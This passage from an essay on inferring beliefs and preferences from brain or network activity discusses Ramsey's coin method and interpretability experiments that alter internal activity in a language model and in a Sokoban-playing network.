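Zynda's example raises another difficulty, because brain activity doesn't come with a scale from 0 to 1. The scientist could use Ramsey's coin. If Dana thinks the coin is fair, and the activity for "I'll be sick" is as strong as the activity for "the coin will land heads", this is evidence that she puts her chance of being sick at 50%. This would work only if her brain represents both probabilities in the same way, and it may have no part that represents probabilities. Her beliefs and preferences could be patterns that an onlooker calculates from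 many parts of her brain, none of which represents a belief or preference on its own.

Researchers can already run some of these tests on artificial networks, because they can change any activity in them. In a 2025 study of the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic asked it to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. When they replaced activity that represented Texas with activity that represented California, the model's answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. So the model was using an intermediate fact to reach its answer. However, this test doesn't involve a choice between outcomes that the model might value.

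A study of Sokoban, also from 2025, comes closer. In this puzzle game, the player pushes boxes onto targets and can easily get them stuck. Thomas Bush and colleagues studied a network that had learned to play by trial and error, without a built-in model of the game. They could read from its activity which way it was going to push each box. When they changed this activity to represent a different route, the network often followed that route. This is good evidence that the network plans and that its plans affect its moves.

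A plan to push a box to the left combines a prediction about the box with an intention to push it. To isolate a belief, researchers could make the network represent a wall where there is none, without changing its input. If the network then detoured around the wall whichever target it was heading for, it would be acting on a belief about the wall rather than a dislike of one route.
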